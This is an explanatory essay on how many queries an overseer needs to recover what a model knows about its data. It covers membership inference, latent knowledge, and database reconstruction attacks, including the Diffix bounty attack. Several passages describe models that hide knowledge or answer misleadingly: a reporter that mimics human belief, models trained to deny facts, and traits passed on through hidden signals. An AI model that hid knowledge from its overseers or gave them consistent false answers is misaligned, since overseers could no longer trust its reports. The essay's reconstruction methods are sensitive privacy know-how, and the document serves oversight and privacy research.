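# How many queries an overseer needs to recover what a model knows about its data

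## Overseers, queries and what a model knows about its data

A developer trains a machine-learning model by running an algorithm that adjusts its parameters, the numbers stored inside it, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Outsiders rarely see those examples, and even the developer cannot easily tell which of them affected the model. An overseer is a person, institution or program that questions the model to find out (papers on auditing often say "auditor"). A query is one question together with its answer, and a query budget is the number of queries an overseer is able or allowed to make.

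The number of queries an overseer needs can be calculated, because an answer of limited length can rule out only a limited share of the possibilities. Data privacy researchers worked out many of the relevant numbers while studying how many statistics an agency can release about a confidential dataset before somebody can work out the individual records. They count this kind of recovery as an attack, but for an overseer it is a successful inspection. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) repeats a textbook law of the field, that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy.

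### Three meanings of a model's knowledge

"What a model knows about its data" can mean which records the developer used for training. Membership inference tries to answer this yes/no question for a given record, such as a patient's file or a novel. It works only to a limited degree on language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled one of the strongest known tests, which requires training many reference models for comparison, to models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that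 membership inference gets harder as the dataset grows relative to the model. They predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for membership inference to be reliable on an average record.

"What a model knows about its data" can also mean the facts and patterns the model learned from the records, regardless of which record supplied them. Morris and colleagues distinguish unintended memorization, the information a model holds about a particular dataset, from generalization, the information it holds about the process that generated the data. If a model outputs the correct value of 2 to the power of 100, the output alone does not show whether the model stored that line from its training text or worked it out.

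It is hard to tell whether a model knows even a single fact, since it can answer one phrasing of a question correctly and another incorrectly. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or internal, from a classifier that reads the model's internal state. On about 1,700 questions put to three open models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the internal score than with the external ones, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. An overseer who relies on repeating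 the question will in practice miss those facts.

Measuring how much a model knows takes far fewer queries than finding out what it knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity to estimate the size of models whose makers do not disclose it. Accuracy closely tracked the logarithm of the parameter count across 93 open models, though an individual estimate can be off by a factor of about three either way. The 1,400 answers indicate how much a model knows, but not which facts it knows beyond those tested.

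Finally, the behaviours that the data gave the model need not resemble anything in the data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then produced disturbing output on subjects unrelated to code. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers and filtered out everything except the numbers. They then trained a "student" copy of the same base model on these numbers, which had no visible connection to owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

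Researchers still disagree about how general that second effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in open models, but only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters and, in most cases, when they changed the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. They could not examine the commercial models behind Cloud and colleagues' main results, because the vendor does not publish its training procedure. The owl experiment is best taken as proof that such transmission can happen, but weak evidence that it happens often.

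A model may hold information that its answers do not convey. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard statement of this problem, using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the system forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts would look just as good. The predictor has to represent the tampering to forecast what the camera will show, so the information exists somewhere inside it. The difficulty is training a second component, the reporter, to output that information when asked. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters fit those answers equally well. A "direct translator"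 converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while a "human simulator" outputs what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only where people cannot tell what happened, so an overseer who asks only about situations people fully understand will never learn which reporter the training produced, however many queries they make.

### Questions, access and answers

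In the simplest query, an overseer asks about one item. In a counting query, the overseer asks how many records have a given property, such as how many patients over 60 have diabetes, and receives a total without any individual records. The overseer can fix the whole list of questions in advance, which is called non-adaptive questioning, or choose each question based on the answers so far, which is called adaptive questioning.

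With black-box access, an overseer can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. With white-box access, the overseer can read or change the model's weights (its trained parameters) or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds a grey-box level for partial access, such as seeing the probabilities of possible outputs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that access to weights, activations and records of the training process allows much closer scrutiny than queries alone.

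However, black-box methods can work better than white-box ones. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it when asked. Both kinds of method helped a second model guess the fact, and the most effective ones were black-box.

The number of queries also depends on how accurate the answers are. An exact answerer always returns the true count, while a noisy one adds random error, either by accident or as a deliberate protection. If the error is fresh each time, the overseer can repeat the question and average the answers, but if the same question always gets the same error, repeating it doesn't help. Noise can also prevent perfect recovery. Two tables that differ in one record give counts that differ by at most one, so an answerer that may be off by one can return identical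 answers for both.

Unlike noise, misleading answers serve to give the overseer a false picture. A misleading answerer can pick a different table and answer every question correctly for that table. The answers are then consistent with each other, so no number of queries exposes the substitution unless the overseer already knows some true entries or has evidence from elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to make the agent honest.

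### The counting lower bound

A lower bound is a number of queries below which no method can succeed. The most basic one comes from counting possibilities. Take a table of n records, each with one unknown bit, 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ such tables. Let every answer take one of m possible values. After T queries the overseer has seen one of at most m^T sequences of answers. This is true of adaptive questioning as well, since each answer can send the overseer down at most m different paths. If two tables produce the same sequence, the overseer cannot tell them apart, so to identify every table m^T must be at least 2ⁿ. Taking logarithms gives

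T ≥ n / log₂ m.

An answer with m possible values carries at most log₂ m bits, and the answers together must carry n.

With n = 1,000 and yes/no answers, m is 2 and each answer carries at most one bit. The overseer therefore needs at least 1,000 queries, and no choice of questions can use fewer than asking about the records one by one. A counting query can return any whole number from 0 to 1,000, so m is 1,001 and each answer carries at most 9.97 bits. Dividing 1,000 by 9.97 gives 100.3, so the overseer needs at least 101 counting queries.

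An overseer can save queries by making them overlap. For example, if A, B, C and D are each 0 or 1, the three totals A+B+D, A+C+D and B+C+D are enough to determine all four. The three answers add up to 2(A+B+C) + 3D, which is odd exactly when D is 1. Subtracting D from each answer then leaves A+B, A+C and B+C, which determine A, B and C.

When Martinsson (2022) reviewed the problem in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback*, nobody had shown that an overseer can get by with 101 queries. Mathematicians know the problem as finding counterfeit coins with a spring scale. The 101 bound treats all 1,001 totals as equally likely. If the bits are like coin tosses, a total over all 1,000 records nearly always falls within 50 of 500, so it carries about 6 bits instead of 10. Non-adaptive questioning therefore needs at least 166 queries. For large n, the best non-adaptive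 lists use about 2n/log₂ n queries, or roughly 200 here, and lists of randomly chosen sets use about 3.2n/log₂ n, or roughly 320. Adaptive questioning might improve on the best fixed list by a factor of two at most, but Martinsson left open whether it improves on it at all.

An overseer may not need every bit. Reconstruction means recovering most of the individual records from answers to aggregate queries, which takes fewer queries than recovering all of them. If 900 correct bits out of 1,000 are enough, one guess works for every table that differs from it in at most 100 places, and there are fewer than 2⁴⁶⁹ such tables. The answers then have to supply only the remaining 531 bits, which takes at least 54 counting queries.

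We can do the same arithmetic for a language model. Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate holds at 8 billion parameters, a model of that size can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, compared with the 7 terabytes of training text they cite for a real model of this size. Extracting all of it with yes/no questions would take at least 28.8 billion queries. Longer answers would reduce that number. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), each token carries at most 17 bits, so answers of 1,000 tokens would lower the minimum to about 1.7 million queries. Ordinary prose is much more predictable, so each token would carry less information and more queries would be needed.

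A hidden behaviour, a tendency that the model acquired in training and does not disclose when asked, is at the other extreme. If the overseer knew it was one of 1,000 listed candidates, ten truthful yes/no answers could identify it. But the bound is almost useless for estimating effort here, because all the effort goes into finding questions that reveal the behaviour.

### From databases to trained models

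A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of queries an overseer needs. To show how many are enough, we can look to the reconstruction theorems, which prove that a modest number of sufficiently accurate counts reveals nearly all of a hidden table. Those theorems are about databases, so applying them to a trained model is an argument by analogy.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Reconstruction*, explain part of the difference. Privacy theorists study an algorithm that takes in a dataset and produces outputs, and they can consider what it would have produced from different data. Somebody questioning a chatbot has only one fixed model and may not know how it was made. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues call recovery in that situation extraction, and they doubt that any single definition of reconstruction fits all cases. They also insist on a baseline for judging recovery.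 If every large image collection contains the Mona Lisa, producing it is no evidence of having recovered anything from a particular image model. For a table of random bits, the baseline is one half, the share that guessing gets right.

The analogy requires four conditions: a known list of items to ask about, questions that each combine many items, answers close to the truth, and an answerer that does not change. A statistical database can meet all four. How well a language model meets each one depends on what the overseer wants to learn, so the conditions need to be checked in each case.

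*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* assumes that the attacker already knows everything in the table except one secret bit per person. An overseer checking 10,000 documents against a training set is in a similar position, because they have a list of the documents and lack only one bit for each, whether it was in the set. But if they want to know what else the model picked up, they have no such list and don't even know n, the number of secret bits.

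Three questions could determine four bits because of mixing, which may be the hardest condition to carry over to language models. A database adds up the records that match a description, but nothing in a language model's ordinary training makes a number in its generated text equal a sum over its training records. An overseer who instead asks about one item at a time loses the reduction in queries that counts provide. Even in a database, some counts mix too little. For example, simple histograms are much less useful to an attacker than counts over random groups.

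The theorems tolerate only small errors in the answers. Language models can make larger errors without any intent to mislead. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, found answers inside a model that never appeared in its output. Li estimates that refusals can also hide tens of percentage points of otherwise answerable questions in heavily safety-tuned models.

Combining a hundred answers makes sense only if they all describe the same thing. Companies often change their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A model's behavior can also change without an update. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, changing the opening instruction often made a trained preference disappear from the answers, even though the model's weights were unchanged.

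## A hidden table of bits recovered from counts

Since 1960, mathematicians have studied how to recover a table of bits from totals, as a puzzle about finding counterfeit coins with a spring scale. The puzzle assumes exact answers. Privacy researchers later worked out what happens when the answers contain errors.

### Exact counts

As in the earlier example, three overlapping totals determine four bits, here x₁ to x₄. Suppose the answers are:

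x₁ + x₂ + x₄ = 2
x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 3
x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 2

The answers add up to 7, an odd number, so x₄ is 1. Subtracting it from each line leaves x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁ + x₃ = 2 and x₂ + x₃ = 1. x₁ and x₃ must both be 1 to add up to 2, so x₂ is 0. The hidden table is 1, 0, 1, 1.

Counts save queries only when a table has at least four records. An exhaustive search in *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) found that three records need three counts, four also need three, and five need four. For larger tables, the paper describes a construction that Lindström published in the 1960s, in which 2ᵏ − 1 counts determine k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ bits for any whole number k. Three counts therefore determine four bits (k = 2), and 255 counts determine 1,024 bits (k = 8). A variant for in-between sizes handles 1,000 bits with 252 counts, more than the roughly 200 given by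 the general formula, 2n/log₂ n, which becomes accurate only for very large n. The saving grows slowly because each count in Lindström's construction determines only about k/2 bits, so a table of ten million records still needs about a million counts.

Kjos-Hanssen proved that the same formula holds when the answers are Jaccard distances instead of counts. The overseer names a set of records and gets back its distance from the hidden set of 1s, which is the share of records in either set that are not in both. An exact similarity score of this kind is therefore about as useful as a count.

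An overseer needs far fewer counts if few of the bits are 1. Suppose that 100 documents on a list of 10,000 were in a training set. Counting over the whole list gives 100. The overseer can then split the list in half, count one half, get the other by subtraction, drop any part that contains none of the 100, and keep splitting. This takes roughly 660 counts. Bshouty, in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale*, reduces the number further by counting pieces of many parts together and using overlapping counts to separate them, as in the example with four bits. The leading term of his formula is 200 counts for this case, although the smaller terms add to that at this size. For an arbitrary table of 10,000 bits, the best fixed list of queries has about 1,500 counts. To check the result, the overseer can ask about each flagged document alone, which would take 100 more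 queries here. *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012) also recommends this step for coins.

All of these methods can fail when a single answer is off by one. If the second total in the example were 2 instead of 3, the three answers would add up to an even number, so the overseer would set x₄ to 0 and get 1, 1, 1, 0. This table fits all three answers, but two of its four bits are wrong.

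### Noisy answers about every subset

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that somebody can recover most of a table from answers to queries about it, even if every answer is somewhat wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* presents their result for a table in which the overseer knows everything about each person, such as age, sex and postcode, except one secret bit. The overseer chooses a property of the known part and asks how many records have both that property and a secret bit of 1. For example, it could ask how many people over 28 have a certain illness. The overseer cannot ask for a person by name, but if no two records have the same identifying information, a detailed enough description can pick out any group of records.

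Let n be the number of records, and suppose that no answer is off by more than αn, for some fraction α. The overseer asks about every subset, which takes 2ⁿ queries, and then picks any table whose totals all lie within αn of the answers. At least one such table exists, because the true one qualifies. Dinur and Nissim's first theorem guarantees that the chosen table has at most 4αn wrong bits. When α is 0.05, the overseer gets at least 80% of the bits right.

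To see why, suppose the chosen table had more than 4αn wrong bits. Some would be 0 in the chosen table and 1 in the true one, and the rest would be the other way round, so at least one of these two groups must contain more than 2αn records. Suppose it is the group whose true bits are 1. The overseer asked about this group, because the queries covered every group. Its true total equals its size, which is more than 2αn, while its total in the chosen table is 0. But both totals must lie within αn of the same answer, so they can differ by at most 2αn, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for the other group. The overseer never needs to know which records are in the group that rules out a bad table.

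*In-class Exercises for Lecture 2 (Reconstruction Part 1)* (Smith, 2025) gives students the case of 2,000 records and counts with errors of up to 100. The theorem guarantees that at most 400 of the recovered bits are wrong. If the bits are random like coin tosses, guessing gets about 1,000 wrong, and the chance of guessing at least three quarters of them correctly is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. When the error reaches 12.5% of n, the guarantee is no better than guessing.

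Smith also asks students to show that the bound is close to the best possible. If a misleading answerer alters αn bits of the table and answers from the altered version, none of its answers is off by more than αn. With a 5% margin of error, it can therefore falsify any 5% of the records.

Nobody can make 2ⁿ queries, which for 1,000 records is a number with 302 digits. But if errors can be as large as 5% of n, no method can recover the table with a practical number of queries. The answerer could discard a random half of the records, compute every total from the other half and double it. Unless the number of queries grew exponentially with n, every doubled total would be off by at most 5% of n. The overseer would learn nothing about the discarded records and could expect to get at most 75% of the bits right.

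### Random subsets and a linear program

An overseer who gets more accurate answers needs far fewer of them. Dinur and Nissim's second theorem originally used about n(log₂ n)² randomly chosen subsets, or 1.8 million for a table of 10,000 records. A later version in the textbook chapter *What is Aggregate?* (2021) needs 20n, or 200,000. If no answer is off by more than E, with high probability at most 256E² of the recovered bits are wrong. The constants are loose, but because the bound grows with the square of E, the overseer recovers nearly all of the table when E is well below √n.

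The procedure has four steps.

1. For each query, toss a coin for every record and include the records that come up heads. Each subset then contains about half of the table. The overseer can draw up the whole list in advance.
2. Ask how many records in each subset have a secret bit of 1.
3. Treat each unknown bit as a number between 0 and 1, with fractions allowed, and find the numbers whose totals best fit the answers. "Best" means that the largest mismatch, t, is as small as possible. Each subset adds two conditions: its total minus the answer is at most t, and the answer minus its total is at most t.
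4. Round each number to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

Step 3 is a linear program, which minimizes a quantity under conditions that involve only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. A table of 10,000 records and 200,000 queries gives 10,001 unknowns and 400,000 conditions, besides the limits of 0 and 1. Allowing fractions saves computing time. A search restricted to whole bits might have to go through all 2ⁿ tables, while the time to solve a linear program grows only as a power of n. However, the provable bound on the number of wrong bits is higher by a logarithmic factor. Rounding does little harm, because a bit comes out wrong only if its number was at least ½ away from the true bit. Few numbers can be that far off if they are close to the true bits overall.

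Random subsets work because any table with many wrong bits gives a noticeably wrong total for some of them. If a candidate table has m wrong bits, a random subset includes about half of them. Each included bit that is 1 instead of 0 raises the candidate's total by one, and each that is 0 instead of 1 lowers it by one. Because the subset is random, these errors rarely cancel completely. They typically leave a difference of about √m/2, which is 10 for 400 wrong bits and 50 for 10,000.

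A difference much larger than E rules the candidate out. For each random subset, the chance that the difference exceeds √m/4 is at least one in ten. If m is 256E², then √m/4 is 4E, and a difference that large puts the candidate's total at least 3E away from the answer. The chance that all 20n subsets fail to rule out a particular bad candidate is at most 0.9²⁰ⁿ, which is less than 1 in 2²ⁿ. There are at most 2ⁿ candidates, so the chance that any bad candidate survives is less than 1 in 2ⁿ.

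The subsets do not have to be random. Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, use a fixed list of only n subsets, where n is a power of two. They number the records from 0 to n − 1 in binary. Each query picks some of the digit positions and covers the records that have an even number of 1s in those positions. For four records, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the queries give

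t = s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₃
a = s₀ + s₂
b = s₀ + s₁
c = s₀ + s₃

and the first bit is s₀ = (a + b + c − t)/2. For larger tables the overseer likewise adds and subtracts all n answers to find each bit, then divides by n/2. The answerer can aim the errors so that they spoil one particular bit, but it cannot spoil many bits at once. In Dwork and Yekhanin's calculation the squared errors in all the recovered numbers add up to at most 9E². Every bit that rounds the wrong way accounts for at least ¼ of that total, so at most 36E² bits can be wrong.

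This list has as many queries as there are records, so with exact answers the overseer could just as well ask about each record alone. The list is better when the answers are noisy. If answers can be off by 10, an answer about one record is useless for telling 0 from 1, but an answer about 5,000 records with the same error still contains some information about each of them, and the overseer can combine thousands of such answers.

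### What √n means for 10,000 records

For 10,000 records, √n is 100, and statisticians already accept errors of about this size. If the 10,000 people are a random sample from a larger population in which half have some property, the number in the sample who have it will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50 through chance alone. A database whose errors stay far below 100 is therefore more precise than most users need, and this extra precision makes reconstruction possible.

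With 10,000 records and errors of up to 10, Dwork and Yekhanin's method leaves at most 3,600 wrong bits, so the overseer gets at least 64% right. The method needs 16,384 queries because the overseer has to pad the table with dummy records until its size is a power of two. The 256E² bound allows 25,600 wrong bits, more than the table holds, so it guarantees nothing. For a table of this size, it beats guessing only for errors of up to 4. With errors of up to 100, neither bound is useful.

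With errors of up to 500, the answerer can defeat the overseer by keeping a random fifth of the records, computing every total from them and multiplying by five. If half of the bits are 1, these totals will typically be off by about 100, and there is a good chance that all 200,000 of them will be within 500 of the true totals. No method can then be expected to get more than about 60% of the bits right, because it can only guess the bits in the four fifths that the answerer left out. An overseer who could ask about every subset would get 80% right with the same error, which is 5% of n, but the number of queries needed would have 3,011 digits.

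These figures assume the answerer can choose the most harmful errors. Random errors do much less damage because they average out. *Reconstruction Attack*, a tutorial from the open-source privacy software project OpenDP, uses a census sample of 100 people in which the hidden bit is whether each person is a US citizen. The known data are 13 attributes such as age, sex and education. After 200 random queries with exact answers, the program recovered all 100 bits. When the answers contained independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2, it recovered 88. Answering "no" for everybody would have got 60 right.

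The 88 is close to what a standard approximation gives. The program uses least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared mismatches. If each answer has an independent error with standard deviation σ, then k random counts leave an error of about 2σ/√(k − n) in each recovered number before rounding. For OpenDP's run this error is 0.4, so 89% of the bits should round correctly. The table below applies the same formula to 10,000 records, next to the results for errors that the answerer chooses.

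| Error in each count | Most harmful errors up to this size | Random errors, 20,000 counts | Random errors, 200,000 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 64% correct | 99% correct | all correct |
| 100 | no guarantee | 60% correct | 86% correct |
| 500 | about 60% at best from 200,000 random counts | 52% correct | 59% correct |

If errors are independent, an overseer can make up for noise with more queries, so √n is not a fixed limit. If the noise doubles, the overseer needs about four times as many queries. To prevent this, an answerer has to add more noise as the number of queries grows. According to *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (Bach, 2020), Dinur and Nissim had already shown that noise proportional to the square root of the number of answers is enough for provable privacy.

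More queries help much less when the answerer chooses the errors. Smith (2025), in *In-class Exercises for Lecture 3 (Reconstruction Part 2)*, gives a theorem that with k queries, where k is between n² and 2ⁿ, the tolerable error grows from √n to about √(n log(k/n)). For 10,000 records, a trillion queries would raise that error only about fivefold.

A larger error in the counts can hide fewer of the bits. When OpenDP rounded every count to the nearest 20, the program recovered 55% of the bits, which is worse than answering "no" every time. When it rounded to the nearest 40, the program recovered 82%. The true counts were mostly close to 20, so rounding to the nearest 20 almost always returned 20. Rounding to the nearest 40 returned 0 or 40, each about half the time, which still showed whether the count was above or below 20.

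### When some answers are completely wrong

So far every answer has been roughly right. In *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007) allow a certain share of the answers to be arbitrary and the rest to contain small errors. The linear program above fails in this setting because one absurd answer would dominate the largest mismatch. They instead minimise the sum of all the mismatches, which limits the influence of a few huge ones, just as one billionaire hardly changes a town's median income.

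The method works as long as fewer than 23.9% of the answers are arbitrary. In the main version, the overseer gives each record a random weight drawn from a bell curve and asks for the weighted total. The true table and a false one give different answers to each query, and for a few queries the difference is especially large. A misleading answerer does best to falsify those. If the falsified queries account for more than half of the total difference, the false table fits the answers better than the true one. With bell-curve weights, the 23.9% of queries with the largest differences account for exactly half, so an answerer who controls more than that share can choose a false table in advance and make the program output it.

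The result is nearly the same when every weight is +1 or −1. Such a query is the total for the records weighted +1 minus the total for the rest, so an overseer who knows the total for the whole table can compute it from one ordinary count.

The number of queries per record does not depend on the size of the table, but it can be very large. As the share of arbitrary answers, ρ, approaches the limit of 0.239, the number in Dwork and colleagues' proof grows roughly as 2π/(0.239 − ρ)³. The formula gives about 2,300 queries per record if 10% of the answers are arbitrary, and about 106,000 if 20% are. Real requirements may be much lower. Dwork and colleagues cite earlier experiments that succeeded using two queries per record with nearly 30% of answers wrong, or four queries per record with 35% wrong, but the errors in those experiments did not depend on the queries or the hidden table.

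The share of wrong answers an overseer can tolerate also depends on how the errors arise. If the answerer must choose which answers to falsify before seeing the queries, the limit rises to just under half. If the errors are random and equally likely to be too high or too low, the overseer can recover the table even when nearly all the answers are wrong, given enough queries.

An overseer with unlimited computing power could tolerate wrong answers to just under half of the queries, even if the answerer sees the queries first. At exactly half, no method can recover the table. Dwork and Yekhanin describe an answerer that uses the true table for half of the queries and a table with every bit reversed for the other half. The overseer then cannot tell a table of all 0s from a table of all 1s. Dwork and colleagues show that if only a quarter of the answers are roughly right, the overseer can still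 produce a list of at most four tables, one of which is nearly correct. An overseer who already knows some of the true bits may be able to tell which one it is.

Sometimes an overseer cares about only one record. Dwork and Yekhanin found a way to recover a single bit using a number of queries that does not depend on the size of the table. Their method uses weighted totals and works for any fixed release of data, where the answers cannot change in response to what the overseer asks. If a quarter of the possible answers are arbitrary and the rest are off by at most 5, then by their formula 330 queries with weights from 0 to 330 find the chosen bit with a probability of at least three quarters. Repeating the procedure makes the result more certain. However, the non-arbitrary answers must be extremely accurate compared with the size of the weights.

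### Which questions work

The methods above require that any two tables that differ in many places give clearly different answers to at least one query on the list. Random subsets and Dwork and Yekhanin's fixed list meet this requirement, and ordinary statistical tables can too.

Marginal tables count the records with a certain combination of attributes, such as the people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan define a k-way marginal query as one that fixes the values of up to k attributes in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2018). They cite earlier proofs that the same √n limit applies when enough of these queries are answered.

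But an overseer should not count queries whose answers follow from the answers to others. The number of ill women, for example, follows from the number of ill people and the number of ill men. If the overseer knows 40 yes/no attributes for each person, there are 10,701 ways to choose up to three of them. Each choice gives one count, the number of people who have all the chosen attributes and a secret bit of 1, and no general rule derives that count from the others. These counts could be just enough to recover a table of 10,000 records. With 20 attributes there are only 1,351 such counts, too few to recover an arbitrary table of that size even if every answer were exact and carried several bits.

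An overseer cannot recover the hidden table from a histogram, which sorts the records into separate groups, for example by age, and gives one total for each group. Each record counts toward only one total, so the overseer cannot combine totals to learn about individual records. If 30 of the 60 people aged 40 to 44 have the illness, no other total helps to show which 30. Histograms are also easy to protect. Adding or removing one person changes only one total, so a little noise in each total is enough, however many groups there are.

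Running totals, also known as threshold queries, can fail even when no answer is off by more than one. The overseer asks for the total of the first record, then of the first two, and so on to the end. If the answers are exact, subtracting each total from the next reveals every bit. But in one of Smith's exercises, the answerer may be off by one. If the hidden bits are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the true totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. The answerer can instead give 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, which are the totals for the opposite table, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the overseer then gets every bit wrong. This works for a table of any length. Each bit affects the difference between only one pair of neighbouring totals, so a tiny error is enough to hide it. With random subsets, by contrast, each record is in about half of the totals.

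### A list of records and a way to mix them

Two of the conditions for using these results, a known list of records and questions that mix them, are easier to meet in a database than they may sound. OpenDP's program can generate thousands of descriptions automatically. It multiplies each of a person's 13 attributes by a random whole number, adds up the results, divides by 691 and includes the person in the subset if the remainder is odd. New random numbers give a new subset. The query system only has to accept these descriptions. Diffix, a commercial database that restricted its users' queries, was a real test of whether an attacker could get round such limits.

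The overseer may not need to know who is on the list. Dwork and colleagues point out that one can label each row with several hash values, numbers that a fixed formula computes from the row's contents. The overseer recovers a secret bit for each set of labels. If more information about a person turns up later, the overseer can compute that person's labels and look up the bit.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to submit any queries. Bach notes that the queries in Dinur and Nissim's second theorem are random, not chosen by the attacker, so the theorem can in principle apply to a large enough set of published tables. The US Census Bureau tested this on its own published tables and then added noise to later ones.

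If the secret bit is membership in a training set, an overseer with a list of 10,000 documents would ask how many of a given 5,000 were in the set, and would need answers that are off by no more than about 10. A developer with an index of its training files could provide these totals, and the theorems would apply to them directly, but they apply only by analogy to answers from the trained model. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) writes in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that no formal framework like Dinur and Nissim's exists for reconstruction from machine-learning models, although researchers have proved some bounds on the risk.

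## Diffix: a commercial database whose noise was too small

Diffix was a program that sat between a company's database and the people who wanted statistics from it. The German startup Aircloak developed it with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and sold it. Sifted, a news site about startups, named the German bank TeamBank as Aircloak's main client.

*Diffix*, by Francis, Probst Eide and Munz, describes a first version that typically added noise with a standard deviation of only two to a count and allowed unlimited queries. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output, requires more noise or a cap on the number of queries, and Diffix's designers thought this was why few organisations used it. They had no proof that Diffix was safe, and suggested offering prizes to people who could break it.

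Users queried Diffix in SQL, the standard database language, and could ask for counts, sums, averages and a few other statistics. They could join conditions with "and" but not with "or". Diffix also withheld any result that covered too few people, with a cut-off that varied randomly around a small number.

### Why repeating a question did not help

If each answer has fresh noise, averaging k answers to the same question reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√k. In a simulation in *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022), averaging about 25 answers brought noise with a standard deviation of 1 below 0.5 in 99% of cases. Rounding the average then gives the exact count. With a standard deviation of 2, this takes about 100 answers.

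Exact counts and totals are dangerous because a user can subtract them. If a computer science department has 34 people and 33 of them are men, subtracting the men's total salary from the department's gives the one woman's salary.

An old defence against averaging is to compute the noise from the text of the query, so that the same query always gets the same noise. But a user can add a condition that excludes no one, such as "age under 1,000", and get a new noise value for the same count. The user can then change the number repeatedly and average the answers to remove most of the noise.

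Diffix instead computed a separate noise value for each condition and added these values together. The condition "department is computer science" produced the same noise in every query that contained it. *Diffix-Birch* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2018) shows how this stops a cleverer kind of averaging. A user counts the people in the department who are 20 and those who are not, adds the two answers, and does the same for 21, 22 and so on. Every pair has the same true total, and the noise from the age conditions averages out. The noise from the department condition is the same each time, so averaging more pairs doesn't remove it.

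Diffix also made part of the noise depend on which people a query counted. Otherwise, a user could find the salary of the only woman in a department by comparing the salary table for the whole department with the table for its men. The counts in the two tables would differ by the same amount at every salary except hers.

The second kind of noise is not enough on its own. TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for census data, repeats the same noise only when two queries count exactly the same people. Asghar and Kaafar (2019) showed in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* that they could remove this noise by averaging the answers to different queries with the same true answer. They tested the attack on synthetic data because real census records are sensitive. When the noise changed each answer by at most 2, they needed 400 queries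 for each value of an attribute to recover the exact counts.

### Random groups from the digits of a client number

Adding noise for each condition also seemed to prevent the reconstruction that Dinur and Nissim had described, which needs counts over random groups of records. The designers assumed that a user would have to describe each record in a group separately, and that each description would add noise with a standard deviation of at least 1. For a group of 50 clients, the total noise would have a standard deviation of about 7, and in general it would grow with the square root of the number of records. The designers reported that reconstruction failed in their own experiments for this reason.

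From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for a successful attack on Birch, the second version of Diffix. Participants could see the full datasets and use what they learned in their attacks. In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) chose a table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. They took the client numbers as known and tried to find out which loans had the status "C".

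Diffix allowed arithmetic on the client numbers, which was enough to select groups that looked random. Cohen and Nissim multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power, and included the client if a chosen digit was small. With the prime 2 and the power 0.5 (a square root), clients 2000 to 2003 give 63.245, 63.261, 63.277 and 63.292, truncated to three decimal places. A query that includes clients whose third decimal digit is below 5 would count clients 2001 and 2003.

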